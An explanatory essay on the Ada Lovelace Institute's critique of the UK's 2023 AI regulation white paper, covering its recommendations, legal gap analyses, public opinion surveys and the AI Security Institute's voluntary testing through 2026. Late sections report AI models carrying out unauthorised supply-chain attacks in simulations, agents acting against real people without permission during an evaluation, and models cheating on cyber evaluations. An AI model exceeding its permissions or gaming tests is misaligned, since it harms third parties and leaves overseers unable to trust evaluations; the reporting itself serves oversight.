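# The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 critique of the UK's AI regulation white paper, and what followed

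## The white paper of March 2023 and the report that answered it

In early 2023 the United Kingdom had no general law on artificial intelligence. Organisations that used AI had to obey whatever existing law covered their activity: data protection law if they processed personal data, the Equality Act 2010 if their systems discriminated, and sector rules if they worked in fields such as finance or medicine. On 29 March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a plan to bring some order to these rules in a white paper, a document in which ministers explain a policy, often before they legislate. The UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) proposed leaving AI to existing regulators and giving them five shared principles, at first without legal force. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute (Ada), an independent research body, published *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), which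 made 18 recommendations for improving the plan.

### How the scheme would work

A regulator is a public body with legal powers over some field. The Financial Conduct Authority supervises financial firms, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency oversees medicines and medical devices, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law in every sector. Each would take the five principles, decide what they required of AI in its own field, and explain this to firms in guidance. Put simply, the principles were:

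- Safety, security and robustness: a system should work reliably and resist attack throughout its life, and the people responsible should keep checking it for risks.
- Transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses AI, and how the system reaches its decisions, to a degree that fits the risk.
- Fairness: a system should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair outcomes in a market.
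- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for the system at each stage, from development to use.
- Contestability and redress: where appropriate, people should be able to challenge a harmful decision. Redress means a person's way of overturning such a decision or getting compensation for it.

On the last principle, the government said it would create no new rights or routes to redress at this stage, so regulators could only clarify existing routes and encourage firms to make them easier to use.

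The white paper illustrates the process with an invented company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, which sells software that shortlists job applicants. The software may discriminate against groups that employers have seldom hired. The ICO would work with the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces equality law, and with the inspectorate for employment agencies. Together they could issue guidance on what the company should disclose, how it should look for bias and how applicants might contest a rejection. The company would follow the guidance with help from published technical standards. The regulators gain no new powers in this example, and their guidance rests on existing law.

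Ministers also declined to write a definition of AI into law. They described AI by two features, adaptivity and autonomy. Adaptivity means that a system learns patterns from data and may do things its programmers did not foresee. Autonomy means that it can make decisions without a person's continuing control. Regulators could build their own definitions from these features. Rules would apply to uses of AI, not to the technology itself, so a chatbot answering customers of an online clothes shop would not face the same requirements as a similar chatbot helping with medical diagnosis.

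Dividing the work among many regulators risks gaps and contradictions, so the government planned "central functions" to deal with them. Teams inside government, which would not themselves be a regulator, would keep a register of AI risks across the economy, look out for new ones, and check whether regulators were interpreting the principles consistently. They would also run a "sandbox", in which companies try out new products with regulators' advice. The teams would identify cases where a regulator lacked the powers to apply a principle, or where no regulator was responsible for a risk, and propose remedies. The government had proposed only a small coordinating layer in 2022, and expanded the plan after businesses and civil society groups asked for more.

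The principles initially had no statutory force, and each regulator could apply them at its discretion. The government expected to introduce a statutory duty later, "when parliamentary time allows", requiring regulators to have regard to the principles, meaning to take them into account. This would have been a light duty. A regulator would have to show that it had considered a principle, but it could then conclude that its sector needed no action. Ministers also reserved the right to drop the duty if monitoring showed that regulators were managing without it. Some regulators had already told ministers that they lacked the statutory basis to consider the principles.

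### The government's reasons

The first reason was timing. Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, wrote in her foreword that rushing to legislate would risk "undue burdens on businesses". Sir Patrick Vallance's review of regulation for new technologies had also warned that hurried rules could stifle innovation. The UK Government worried most about small companies, since the vast majority of digital technology businesses employ fewer than 50 people and few of them can afford both lawyers and product development. But industry had also told ministers that the existing patchwork of rules was a burden, because a small firm could not easily tell which ones applied to it. This was the case for having shared principles.

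Ministers also trusted the regulators' knowledge of their own fields. Software that spots superficial scratches on machinery in a power station poses little danger, although a crude rule might class everything there as high risk. A specialist can tell the difference, and can also weigh the harm of not using AI where it would make people safer. The government thought a new AI-only regulator would add confusion and probably clash with existing regulators.

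The government also hoped to learn from experience. The technology was changing quickly, and a scheme without statutes could change with it. This argument has force, but it depends on somebody noticing when the scheme is failing and on ministers then acting. The central functions were meant to detect failures. The government said it expected to act on them, but gave no date.

The European Union was taking the opposite course. Its proposed AI Act, which Ada expected to become law in 2024, would ban some uses of AI, place strict legal requirements on high-risk uses in fields such as healthcare and transport, and apply lighter rules to the rest.

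### Ada's position

The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that pays for research on education, welfare and justice, set Ada up in early 2018 and funds it. The foundation's partners in setting it up included the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, the technology industry's trade body. Ada describes its mission as making data and AI work "for people and society", and it aims to represent people who have little power in debates about technology. It therefore approached the white paper from the point of view of the people AI systems make decisions about.

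Ada had also helped to shape the plan it was now criticising. In late 2021, when the government was promising a white paper for early 2022, Farmer and Parker (2021) advised ministers on what to put in it in *Regulate to innovate*, a report for Ada. They wanted a central function to oversee statutory rules for AI that would apply in every domain. Individual regulators would have to turn those rules into codes of practice for their sectors, and would get more money and perhaps more powers to do so.

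In July 2023 Ada listed the central functions and the "domain-neutral statutory rules" among the recommendations that the government had adopted. This is fair for the central functions but too generous for the rules, because the white paper's principles were domain-neutral but not statutory. Their lack of legal force was a large part of what Ada went on to criticise.

This history explains why Ada accepted the sector-based design rather than asking for a British copy of the EU's AI Act or a single regulator for AI. It even thought other countries might copy the design. The closest it came to proposing a different one was to suggest that ministers consider a "backstop regulator" for areas that no existing body covered. Ada and the government disagreed about whether the scheme, as the government planned to run it, would do what the five principles described.

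Ada rejected the idea that rules and innovation conflict. Farmer and Parker argued that clear rules free companies to experiment because they no longer have to guess at their legal and reputational risks, and pointed to British life sciences and financial technology as industries that had done well under firm regulation. The examples are suggestive, but they cannot show how the same industries would have done under looser rules. Ministers conceded part of the point, writing that product safety law had pushed companies to invent safer products. The two sides disagreed about how soon binding rules should come and how much anyone needed to know before writing them.

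### Three tests and 18 recommendations

The Ada report used the government's own principles as its standard and set three tests for whether the scheme could deliver them. In its recommendations, an ex ante measure is one that applies before any harm occurs, such as a safety check, and an ex post measure is one that comes afterwards, such as a complaint or a claim for compensation. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, on which other companies build many different products.

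| Test | Ada's question | Recommendations | What Ada asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Will the principles reach the whole economy? | 1–5 | Rethink a pending data protection bill; review legal rights and extend them where necessary; set out people's rights in one statement; explore an "AI ombudsman" to help people with complaints; explain how the principles will apply where no regulator is in charge |
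| Capability | Do regulators and others have the powers and resources they need? | 6–12 | A statutory duty on regulators; common powers, including ex ante powers over developers; clearer law on liability; much more funding; a funded role for civil society groups; support for technical standards and independent checks |
| Urgency | Will protection arrive soon enough? | 13–18 | Parliamentary time for a law on foundation models; a review of how to enforce existing law against them; pilot projects to monitor AI; compulsory reporting by developers; a wider range of voices at the government's AI Safety Summit; public investment in AI |

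Under the urgency test, Ada argued that companies would have built risky new models into everyday products by mid-2024, when it expected the first version of the government's framework, and that bad practice would then be harder to undo. It addressed some of its recommendations on urgency to the Foundation Model Taskforce, a £100 million research team that the government had announced in April 2023.

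The 18 recommendations vary widely in strength. Ada told the government to introduce a statutory duty, but only to "explore" an ombudsman and a common set of powers, and to "consider" public investment. The government could study the ombudsman, reject it and still have done what Ada asked. The firmest demands concern the statutory duty, regulators' funding and legislation for foundation models, so they are the fairest ones to judge later events against.

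### The evidence, and what the public wanted

Ada drew on two roundtables, a legal analysis it commissioned from the law firm AWO, desk research that included its own earlier work, and a national survey. The roundtables included the AI developers DeepMind and Hugging Face, the Trades Union Congress, the consumer group Which?, the ICO, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the government's Office for AI. Ada noted that attendance did not amount to endorsement. Most of the case against the white paper is legal and institutional reasoning, which readers can check against the statutes and the regulators' budgets. Ada used the survey to show that people wanted regulation.

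That survey was the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023). In November and December 2022, 4,010 adults in Great Britain, from a panel that a polling company had recruited by random sampling, answered questions on 17 uses of AI. The uses ranged from unlocking a phone by face to autonomous weapons, and each person gave views on nine of them. Asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 62% chose laws and regulations and 59% chose clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI's decision. The most common answer to who should make sure AI is used safely was an independent regulator, chosen by 41%.

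The 62% supports Ada's case less than it first appears to. Someone who wanted laws and regulations might have been content with the white paper, which also offered regulation of a kind, and the question did not mention legal duties or costs. The 59% is more relevant to the dispute, because the government had just ruled out new routes to redress. Ada's summary of the survey also emphasised the worrying findings. Ada wrote that most people were concerned about risks from a broad range of AI systems, but the survey found that a majority were somewhat or very concerned about six of the 17 uses and a majority saw benefits in 11. Nine in ten thought AI was beneficial for detecting the risk of cancer.

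OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after the fieldwork began, so most of these answers come from people who had not yet encountered it. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute most recently repeated the survey for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), polling 3,513 UK residents between 25 October and 24 November 2024. By then 40% had used a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The share who said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable had risen from 62% to 72%, and 65% said the same of procedures for appealing against AI decisions.

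This second wave covered eight uses of AI, six of them repeated from the first. People saw about as much benefit in most of the repeated uses as before, but they worried more. Concern about using AI to assess people's eligibility for welfare benefits rose from 44% to 59%. Perceived benefits outweighed concerns for five of the six repeated uses in the first wave, but for only three in the second. Some of the change may come from differences in method, because the two waves used different panels and the second took in the whole UK. But a ten-point rise between samples of this size is too large to be explained by chance.

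Ada ran a separate national poll in late 2025, which it described in Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*. The poll found that 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. This figure is not directly comparable with the 41% from 2022, when people were asked to choose who should be responsible for safety. The poll does show wide support for a regulator that Ada had stopped short of demanding in 2023.

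## July 2023: the gaps in legal protection and in regulators' powers

The white paper relied on existing regulators to apply the five principles, so the principles could cover only what those regulators oversaw. Ada thought regulators in finance and pharmaceuticals could plausibly build the principles into their existing checks. Customers of financial firms could also take complaints to a free ombudsman, who settles disputes outside the courts. But the UK had built up this kind of oversight in few of the fields where AI posed serious risks.

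### Where no regulator was in charge

Ada named four areas of weak coverage. No regulator comprehensively monitored recruitment and employment, even within regulated sectors. Education and policing had an uneven network of regulators. There was often no regulator for central government work, such as administering benefits or detecting tax fraud, or for parts of the private sector, such as retail. Public bodies have extra legal duties, including a duty to consider how their decisions affect equality. But it was unclear who would make sure that a benefits office followed the white paper's principles, and government was already using AI to look for fraud.

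The UK Government accepted that some risks might fall outside every regulator's remit, but replied that not every new risk needs a regulatory response and that the central functions would find the important gaps. It gave the example of self-driving vehicles. Road safety law works by licensing human drivers, so it is poorly suited to software that drives, and ministers had stepped in to plan new rules. The example offers limited reassurance about other gaps, because carmakers wanted clearer law before they put self-driving cars on the road, which gave ministers a reason to act. An employer can start using software to set shifts without any change in the law, so nobody with influence needs to press for one.

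Where there is no sector regulator, people depend mostly on two general laws: the Equality Act and the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. Ada hired the law firm AWO to work out how much protection these and other laws would give.

### AWO's three cases

Ada asked AWO to consider three situations in which AI might cause unintended harm. In the first, an employer uses software to manage shifts. In the second, a lender analyses biometric data (measurements of a person's body, such as the face or voice) as part of a mortgage application. In the third, the Department for Work and Pensions uses a chatbot built on a foundation model to advise people applying for benefits. The lawyers assumed that the government had carried out its plan and that Parliament had passed the pending Data Protection and Digital Information Bill unchanged. They asked five questions about each situation, and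 Ada printed their ratings before AWO's own publication.

| Question | Shift software | Biometric mortgage check | Benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the organisation meet legal requirements in advance? | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Is a regulator likely to prevent the harm by enforcing them? | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Could the person find out about the harm and prove it? | Low/medium | Poor | Poor |
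| Does the person have a legal right to redress? | Medium | Good | Medium |
| Is it practical to enforce that right? | Impractical | Practical | Practical |

Suppose an employer's shift-scheduling software starts giving a worker shorter and less predictable hours. The UK GDPR and the Equality Act impose some requirements on the employer before it uses the software, but these do not cover all the possible harms or stop the employer from using it. The ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforce these laws. AWO thought neither regulator was likely to prevent the harm, because both had limited information, powers and resources, and because of how they approached enforcement.

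The worker might then notice the problem on a payslip, since employment law gives people some rights to pay statements, but the payslip would not explain why the software had cut the hours. The worker could have a legal claim if the software's decision was discriminatory or the employer had broken data protection law. If the employer dismissed the worker, employment law would cover some harms. None of these laws gives workers a claim over working conditions in general.

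Even a worker with a good claim would find it hard to pursue. They would have to bring a civil case over a breach of the UK GDPR. Employment tribunals hear claims under equality and employment law, but the worker needs the right employment status or a characteristic that equality law protects, such as race or disability. Someone whose hours had simply got worse could have no remedy.

The mortgage applicant is better off, largely because the Financial Conduct Authority focuses on one sector and has strong enforcement powers. AWO thought the authority's rules, together with the general laws, might forbid the lender from using the system as described. Consumer groups could also alert the authority through a "super-complaint", a formal complaint about a problem affecting many customers. The applicant would struggle to see how the algorithm had reached its decision, but could complain to the Financial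 Ombudsman Service for free.

In the benefits case, the legal protections are weaker at preventing harm than at providing redress. The UK GDPR probably would not rule out the chatbot. Government guidance on AI in public bodies is not binding, and nobody monitors whether departments follow it. The ICO is the only enforcer, and it takes a light-touch approach to public bodies. For redress, a claimant can appeal against a benefit decision, or use the department's voluntary scheme for people harmed by its poor administration and then go to the Parliamentary Ombudsman. The scheme may not cover all the losses from bad advice.

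People can use these routes only after discovering that something has gone wrong. AWO rated the chances of that as poor in the mortgage and benefits cases. People were least likely to discover a problem in these two cases, which were also the only ones with practical redress. A benefits claimant would gain more from a regulator that checked the chatbot before the department launched it than from a new complaints service.

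The three cases show that gaps exist, but not how common they are. Ada picked the situations, and none came from schools, policing or retail. The ratings are lawyers' judgements without a common scale, so it is unclear whether "low", "limited" and "poor" mean different things. The mortgage case supports Ada's view that a strong sector regulator makes a difference, but the cases also differ in the technology and who uses it.

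Ada also overstated the results when it cited them as evidence that people lacked protection "under existing legislation". AWO had assumed that the data bill, which Ada expected to weaken the law, was already in force. The ratings therefore do not separate the faults of the existing law from those of the bill. Still, many of AWO's reasons, such as the regulators' shortage of resources, would hold without the bill. Alex Lawrence-Archer, a solicitor at AWO, was more careful in Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, saying the gaps meant that harms "may not be sufficiently prevented or addressed".

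Ada and AWO later analysed how the law applies to AI assistants, including the newest chatbots that can carry out tasks. They found that the law of England and Wales gave "no meaningful protection" against the harms these assistants cause, according to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025). Wiggin's *Advanced AI Assistants* quotes a milder conclusion, that the protection is "insufficient". Because the same two organisations produced both analyses, the second extends the argument to newer products but does not independently confirm the first.

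### Rights and redress: recommendations 1 to 5

Recommendation 1 was to rethink parts of the data bill. Article 22 of the UK GDPR banned organisations, with a few exceptions, from using automation alone to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. The bill would lift the ban for many kinds of decision and require safeguards instead, such as a way to contest the result. Ada objected to this change and to proposals to reduce the record-keeping and risk assessment required of organisations and to limit the ICO's freedom to issue guidance independently of ministers.

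The government department responsible for AI replied in Decision Marketing's *Govt warned AI ‘light touch’ will cause weighty issues* that the bill "preserves protections around automated decision-making", because organisations would still have to tell people about automated decisions, let them challenge the results and correct mistakes where appropriate. Matt Davies of Ada countered that the burden of proof would move from the organisation to the individual. The department was describing protections that apply after a decision, while Ada was worried about losing a rule that applied before it. AWO's ratings support Ada's concern, since challenging a decision was already the hard part for many people. The promised information would help only if it was detailed enough for people to recognise a mistake.

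In Recommendation 2, Ada asked ministers to review people's rights under the UK GDPR and the Equality Act, and to legislate where these fell short. Its main example was biometrics. Ada had commissioned an independent legal review and convened a council of 50 members of the public, and concluded that people did not accept biometric technology without limits and that the law did not set such limits. The government maintained that there was "already a comprehensive framework", Computer Weekly reported. Elsewhere in its report, Ada suggested a right to more meaningful information about individual decisions, including those that are only partly automated. This would address the weakness that AWO found in all three cases.

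In Recommendation 3, Ada asked the government to explain in one place what protection people could expect, without creating new rights. The white paper envisaged joint guidance from regulators, but mainly for businesses. Ada suggested something like the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which has no legal force but publicly set out how the American government intended to act.

Recommendation 4 proposed an "AI ombudsman" for people with nowhere obvious to complain. It would be a single point of contact for people harmed as citizens, customers or workers. It would help resolve complaints, send people to the right regulator when it could not, and tell the government what kinds of harm were occurring. Ada pointed out that businesses would get an advice service and a sandbox to help them with the new scheme, while the public would get no equivalent. It suggested piloting the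 ombudsman, which it thought would be fairly cheap.

Ada wanted the ombudsman to represent the individual, but left open how this would fit with an ombudsman's usual role of deciding disputes impartially. A firm would have little reason to accept a ruling from the complainant's representative. An ombudsman also could not easily help the worker with worse shifts if the employer had broken no rule. That worker would first need the new rights that recommendation 2 might lead to.

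Ada thought its first four recommendations could provide a minimum standard of protection, but that the five principles promised more. In Recommendation 5, it therefore asked ministers to say how the principles would apply where no regulator was clearly responsible, perhaps by widening an existing regulator's remit or creating the backstop regulator. Public Law Project's *AI white paper consultation response* (2023) described a joint statement that went further. In it, the legal charity and 29 other organisations and individuals called for a specialist regulator that would oversee all AI and could audit public bodies' automated tools without waiting for a complaint. Such a regulator would deal with the benefits chatbot more directly than anything Ada firmly recommended.

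### What the regulators could not do

Extending a regulator's remit achieves little if the regulator cannot act. The Ada Lovelace Institute expected some regulators to set aside the white paper's principles when these seemed to conflict with their legal duties, because statutory duties take precedence over policy.

Regulators also needed access to a system's code, data and infrastructure to carry out a technical audit, and not all of them could demand it. Education regulators, for example, had no power to make organisations publish particular data or give it to the people using their services. Without such access, a regulator would have to rely on the owner's voluntary disclosures to judge whether a system was fair or secure.

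Many regulators also looked at technology only when somebody used or sold it, which Ada argued was too late for foundation models. If the underlying model has a fault, the regulator may be able to act only against the business using the product, which may be unable to fix that fault.

Regulators were also short of money and expertise. The UK Government's own research had found gaps in many regulators' technical knowledge of AI, their understanding of how different sets of rules apply to the same product, and their information about how companies were using the technology. The government was considering a shared pool of experts. Ada liked that idea but thought regulators would also need substantial new funds, particularly the ICO and the EHRC, whose responsibilities were very wide for their resources. Parliament was still examining the problem in February 2026, when the ICO, the EHRC and the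 communications regulator Ofcom gave evidence to a committee looking at whether regulators had the resources and powers to deal with AI, Computer Weekly reported.

AWO also said that the ICO and the EHRC "have not always made full use of the powers they have." This complicates the case for new powers, since a regulator reluctant to use its existing ones may not use new ones either. It also helps to explain why Ada wanted regulators to account publicly for their progress.

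### The duty, liability and money: recommendations 6 to 12

In Recommendation 6, Ada proposed a statutory duty on regulators to have regard to the principles. (The report's summary has "legislators", a misprint.) Ada thought the duty the government had in mind was too weak on its own, because a regulator could meet it with little evidence and without changing what it did.

Ada wanted obligations that would show when regulators or the government failed to act. Regulators would report to Parliament on their progress against set measures, giving it a basis for questioning them. They would also publish open data that outsiders could use to judge whether the scheme was reducing the risks. When a regulator or the central functions found a risk that existing rules handled badly, the government would be formally required to consider it and respond, ideally in public. Ada did not propose the measures,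 though much would depend on them, since counting pieces of guidance is much easier than measuring whether decisions have become fairer.

In Recommendation 7, Ada asked the government to explore a common set of powers for regulators, so that a person's protection would depend less on which regulator was responsible. Regulators might be able to demand information from companies that develop or use AI and, where appropriate, make them publish it. They might also set safety requirements that developers had to meet before releasing a product to the public, and require companies to notify them when they began developing higher-risk systems.

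Recommendation 8 asked the government to clarify liability, meaning who pays when AI causes harm. The companies involved could in principle settle this by contract, but Ada argued that large developers could use their market power to push the risk onto smaller businesses and the public. This would be especially bad for Britain, whose companies were stronger at building and selling products based on AI than at developing the underlying models. The UK Government agreed that responsibility should fall on whoever was best placed to manage a risk. It feared that businesses might avoid AI if they carried too much liability, and that developers might be held back if they had to answer for every use of their models. It concluded that it was "too soon to make decisions about liability".

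In Recommendation 9, Ada called for much more funding for AI regulation. It compared AI with civil nuclear power, aviation, medicines, roads and railways, where regulation costs tens of millions of pounds a year or more. It argued that a technology used throughout the economy would need funding on a similar scale, whether one regulator or many did the work. The comparison gives only a rough idea of the cost, because a nuclear regulator inspects a limited number of sites with similar dangers, while AI regulators would face a vast number of uses, many of them harmless. Ada did not estimate how many inspectors would be needed or say who should pay for them.

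Recommendations 10 to 12 would give charities, unions and consumer groups a formal role in regulation, fund their work, and support technical standards and independent checks on AI.

### The case for waiting

The UK Government's best argument for delaying legislation was that it did not yet know what a good law would require. A statute might put duties on the wrong companies, whereas Parliament could pass a narrower law once there was evidence of a particular problem. Industry strongly supported starting without legislation. Ministers also expected technical standards and independent testing to manage some of the risks in the meantime. Ada supported these tools, but warned that the market for testing AI was too new to be relied on to catch every risk.

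The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published a more thorough defence of light regulation, Kir Nuthi's *An Overview of the UK’s New Approach to AI*. Nuthi argued that rules focused on outcomes can correct harm without imposing costs on companies that have done nothing harmful. This is a serious objection to recommendation 7. Safety requirements that apply before release impose costs on every developer they cover, including those whose products would have been safe anyway, and Ada did not estimate those costs.

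Nuthi even thought the white paper assumed too readily that regulation was necessary, because companies also behave well to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. This argument is weakest in AWO's cases, because a company's reputation suffers only if people learn of the harm, and the worker in the shift case would find it impractical to sue. Nuthi also doubted that people must trust AI before they will use it, noting that ChatGPT had gained 100 million users in two months. That is a fair reply to the claim, made by both Ada and ministers, that regulation would help AI to spread, but it applies less to people who never chose the system, such as a worker whose employer sets shifts by software.

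There was good reason to gather evidence before legislating on liability, because a mistaken law could do lasting damage. The case for waiting was weaker for more ICO funding or a pilot ombudsman, since both would have been easy to reverse and could have supplied some of the evidence that ministers said they needed.

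## Foundation models and the AI Safety Institute, 2023 to 2026

Most of Ada's last six recommendations were about foundation models, such as the one behind the benefits chatbot in AWO's third case. Ada thought these models undermined the white paper's division of work among sector regulators.

The developer of a foundation model is "upstream" of the companies that use it. It trains the model and often sells access through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted that by July 2023 foundation models were already part of Microsoft's Bing search engine and Office 365, a language-learning app and a video game. A flaw in one model can reappear in every product that relies on it. If a bank's customer adviser and a clinic's record-keeping software both use a model that tends to invent facts, different regulators deal with the bank and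 the clinic, but neither supervises the developer.

A foundation model also has no single purpose for a sector regulator to assess, and it may gain new abilities when its developer uses more data and computing power. Some developers keep their models on their own computers, where they can correct or withdraw them, but others publish theirs for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall the copies.

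A few large companies build most foundation models, because building them takes enormous amounts of money and data. Ada named Google, Microsoft and Meta, and noted that almost 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. It feared that one small regulator would struggle to challenge such firms. But concentration also helps a regulator, which can watch a handful of developers more closely than the thousands of businesses that use their models. The white paper's focus on how AI is used still makes sense for many risks, and Ada wanted rules for developers in addition to sector regulation.

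### Parliamentary time and compulsory reporting: recommendations 13 to 18

Because parliamentary time is scarce, Ada asked the government in Recommendation 13 to set some aside immediately, along with resources, for a law on foundation models. It expected that powers over developers before they release a model, clearer liability and compulsory reporting would all need a new statute.

Under Recommendation 16, developers would have to tell the government when they began large training runs, giving it early warning of more capable models. They would also have to provide access to their training data, the results of their in-house audits, and information about their supply chains. Ada wanted these requirements to cover all powerful foundation models available in the UK. It thought a rule limited to "frontier" models, the most advanced ones, would be hard to define and soon go out of date.

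Ada accepted that reporting could begin without a law. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had recently promised to give the government early or priority access to models for safety research. Ada suggested building on these promises with voluntary terms or enforceable contracts, which the government could agree quickly, and making the requirements compulsory later.

In Recommendation 14, Ada asked for a review of what prevented regulators from enforcing existing law against foundation models. It thought many popular models' compliance with data protection, equality and copyright law was "questionable". In February 2024, the UK Government pointed to a review of foundation models by the Competition and Markets Authority and to updated ICO guidance on AI. These covered parts of the issue, but neither was the general review of enforcement that Ada wanted.

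Recommendation 15 proposed pilot projects to monitor AI, so that the government would depend less on the industry for information. Recommendation 17 concerned the attendance and agenda of the AI Safety Summit. In Recommendation 18, Ada asked ministers to consider paying for kinds of AI that the market neglected, such as data tools for local councils, but doubted that a public rival to GPT-4 would be worth the cost. The government committed more than £1.5 billion to public supercomputers in 2023. The funding gives researchers computing power without directing it to the uses Ada had in mind.

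### What "safety" should mean

Ada wanted the government to define AI safety as protection from the whole range of harms that AI causes, including redress for people already harmed. It sorted these harms into four groups:

- Accidental harms, when a system fails or behaves unexpectedly, such as a self-driving car crash or discrimination in sifting job applications.
- Misuse, such as generating misinformation.
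- Structural harms to society or the economy, such as the loss of jobs to automation.
- Upstream harms from making the system, such as poor working conditions, environmental damage or improper use of personal data.

In 2023 some commentators warned that AI might threaten human existence, and others thought the warnings had no basis in evidence. Ada did not take a side, and argued that present and extreme risks required the same institutional capabilities, particularly regulators' ability to examine developers.

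This argument is convincing where the regulator needs information. An inspector with access to training data might find both the skewed records that make a model discriminate and the biological data that could help someone make a weapon. It is weaker for other powers. The worker in AWO's first case needs an explanation for the shorter hours and a right to challenge the employer, neither of which testing a developer's model would provide. Complaints and compensation would do little about a catastrophe. A government can also build expertise in examining developers and direct most of it at extreme risks, as the British government later did.

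### From the Taskforce to AISI

The government modelled its £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce on the taskforce that had secured Covid-19 vaccines. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, led the new taskforce. In November 2023 it became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), with Hogarth as chair.

That month Rishi Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK Government, 28 countries and the EU attended, along with people from industry, universities and civil society. This partly met Ada's request for voices from outside governments and large companies. Ada also wanted the summit to discuss nearer risks alongside extreme ones, but the governments' joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration, was about frontier AI. Leading developers promised to share their most powerful models with governments for testing.

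AISI's access to unreleased models still rests on such promises, and no Act of Parliament gives it powers. The AI Security Institute, as AISI is now called, described itself in mid-2026 as a research organisation inside the government's science department, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. That budget is comparable to the "tens of millions" a year that Ada had cited for safety regulators in other industries. But AISI is not a regulator, and it cannot stop a release or compel a company to hand over a model. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," but he had no power to make them comply.

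The government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), which dates the change to January, describes the new name as reflecting a broader mandate that covers both safety and security. By Ada's definition, the mandate remained narrow. AISI has since published work on fraud, cybercrime and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, all of which fall under misuse. It has also studied a few structural questions, such as whether chatbots misinform voters and how much AI speeds up office work. Its published work to October 2026 includes no evaluation of bias in hiring or benefits decisions, or of the working conditions of people who prepare training data.

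### What voluntary access has produced

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) tested 16 models in its first year, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. At that time, the government still planned to give the institute statutory powers. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart examined new versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release. By December 2025 the institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, had tested more than 30 models.

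The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some findings that a developer might not have chosen to publicise. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks reach their victims through software that the victims rely on.

Two months earlier, during a routine AISI cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had acted against real people and organisations without permission. AISI disclosed the incident, investigated why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had behaved that way, and tightened the security of its tests. From the investigation, it also learned wider lessons about how models behave and how people can oversee them, which it could hardly have done without working with the model directly.

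Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models went on sale. They also note that other countries' institutes use its free testing software, and that AISI attracts technical experts despite paying less than the private sector.

Even a law giving AISI access to every model would leave doubts about what its tests prove. Ada examined this by reviewing the research literature and interviewing developers, testing companies, academics and civil society groups. According to IT Pro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, it concluded that evaluations are useful but cannot establish on their own that a product is safe. Some of AISI's later findings support this. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of cyber capability,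 and that a model's measured ability changed when testers let it use more computing power.

### The case for relying on goodwill

In February 2024 the UK Government applied the white paper's argument for flexibility to developers, preferring voluntary measures for now. It accepted that every country would eventually need some compulsory measures, but said it would legislate only once it was confident this was right. Narayan was still defending the voluntary system in August 2026, though he declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

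AISI says developers keep working with it because its tests are rigorous and reproducible. Voluntary cooperation can also give AISI access that lawmakers might not think to require. For example, AISI has tested the systems that AI companies use internally to monitor their own models. A company under a legal duty might provide only what the law listed. But the government could hold a power to compel cooperation and use it only when a company refused, so the value of voluntary cooperation is a weak argument against having such a power.

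By July 2026 Ada wanted a dedicated AI regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it found harm. This was a firmer demand than any it had made in 2023. Ada described AISI as technically world-class but dependent on companies' cooperation and disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). No regulator had a duty to act even when AISI found a serious danger.

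Ten weeks later, AISI's access came into doubt. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure the systems were secure before sharing them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, so the White House's request may not have been the start of the problem. The Trump administration dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

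The episode supports Ada's warning about dependence on goodwill, but it also shows a weakness in Ada's remedy. The companies are American, and a British law could have left them facing conflicting demands from two governments. According to the University of Surrey, the US government had already required licences in June 2026 before Anthropic could release its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones in time, so it switched the models off for everyone until the US lifted the controls on 1 July. A British power to compel access would work best against a company that was reluctant for its own reasons and wanted to sell in the UK. The UK would need an agreement with Washington to deal with an American export ban, as the Surrey paper recommended.

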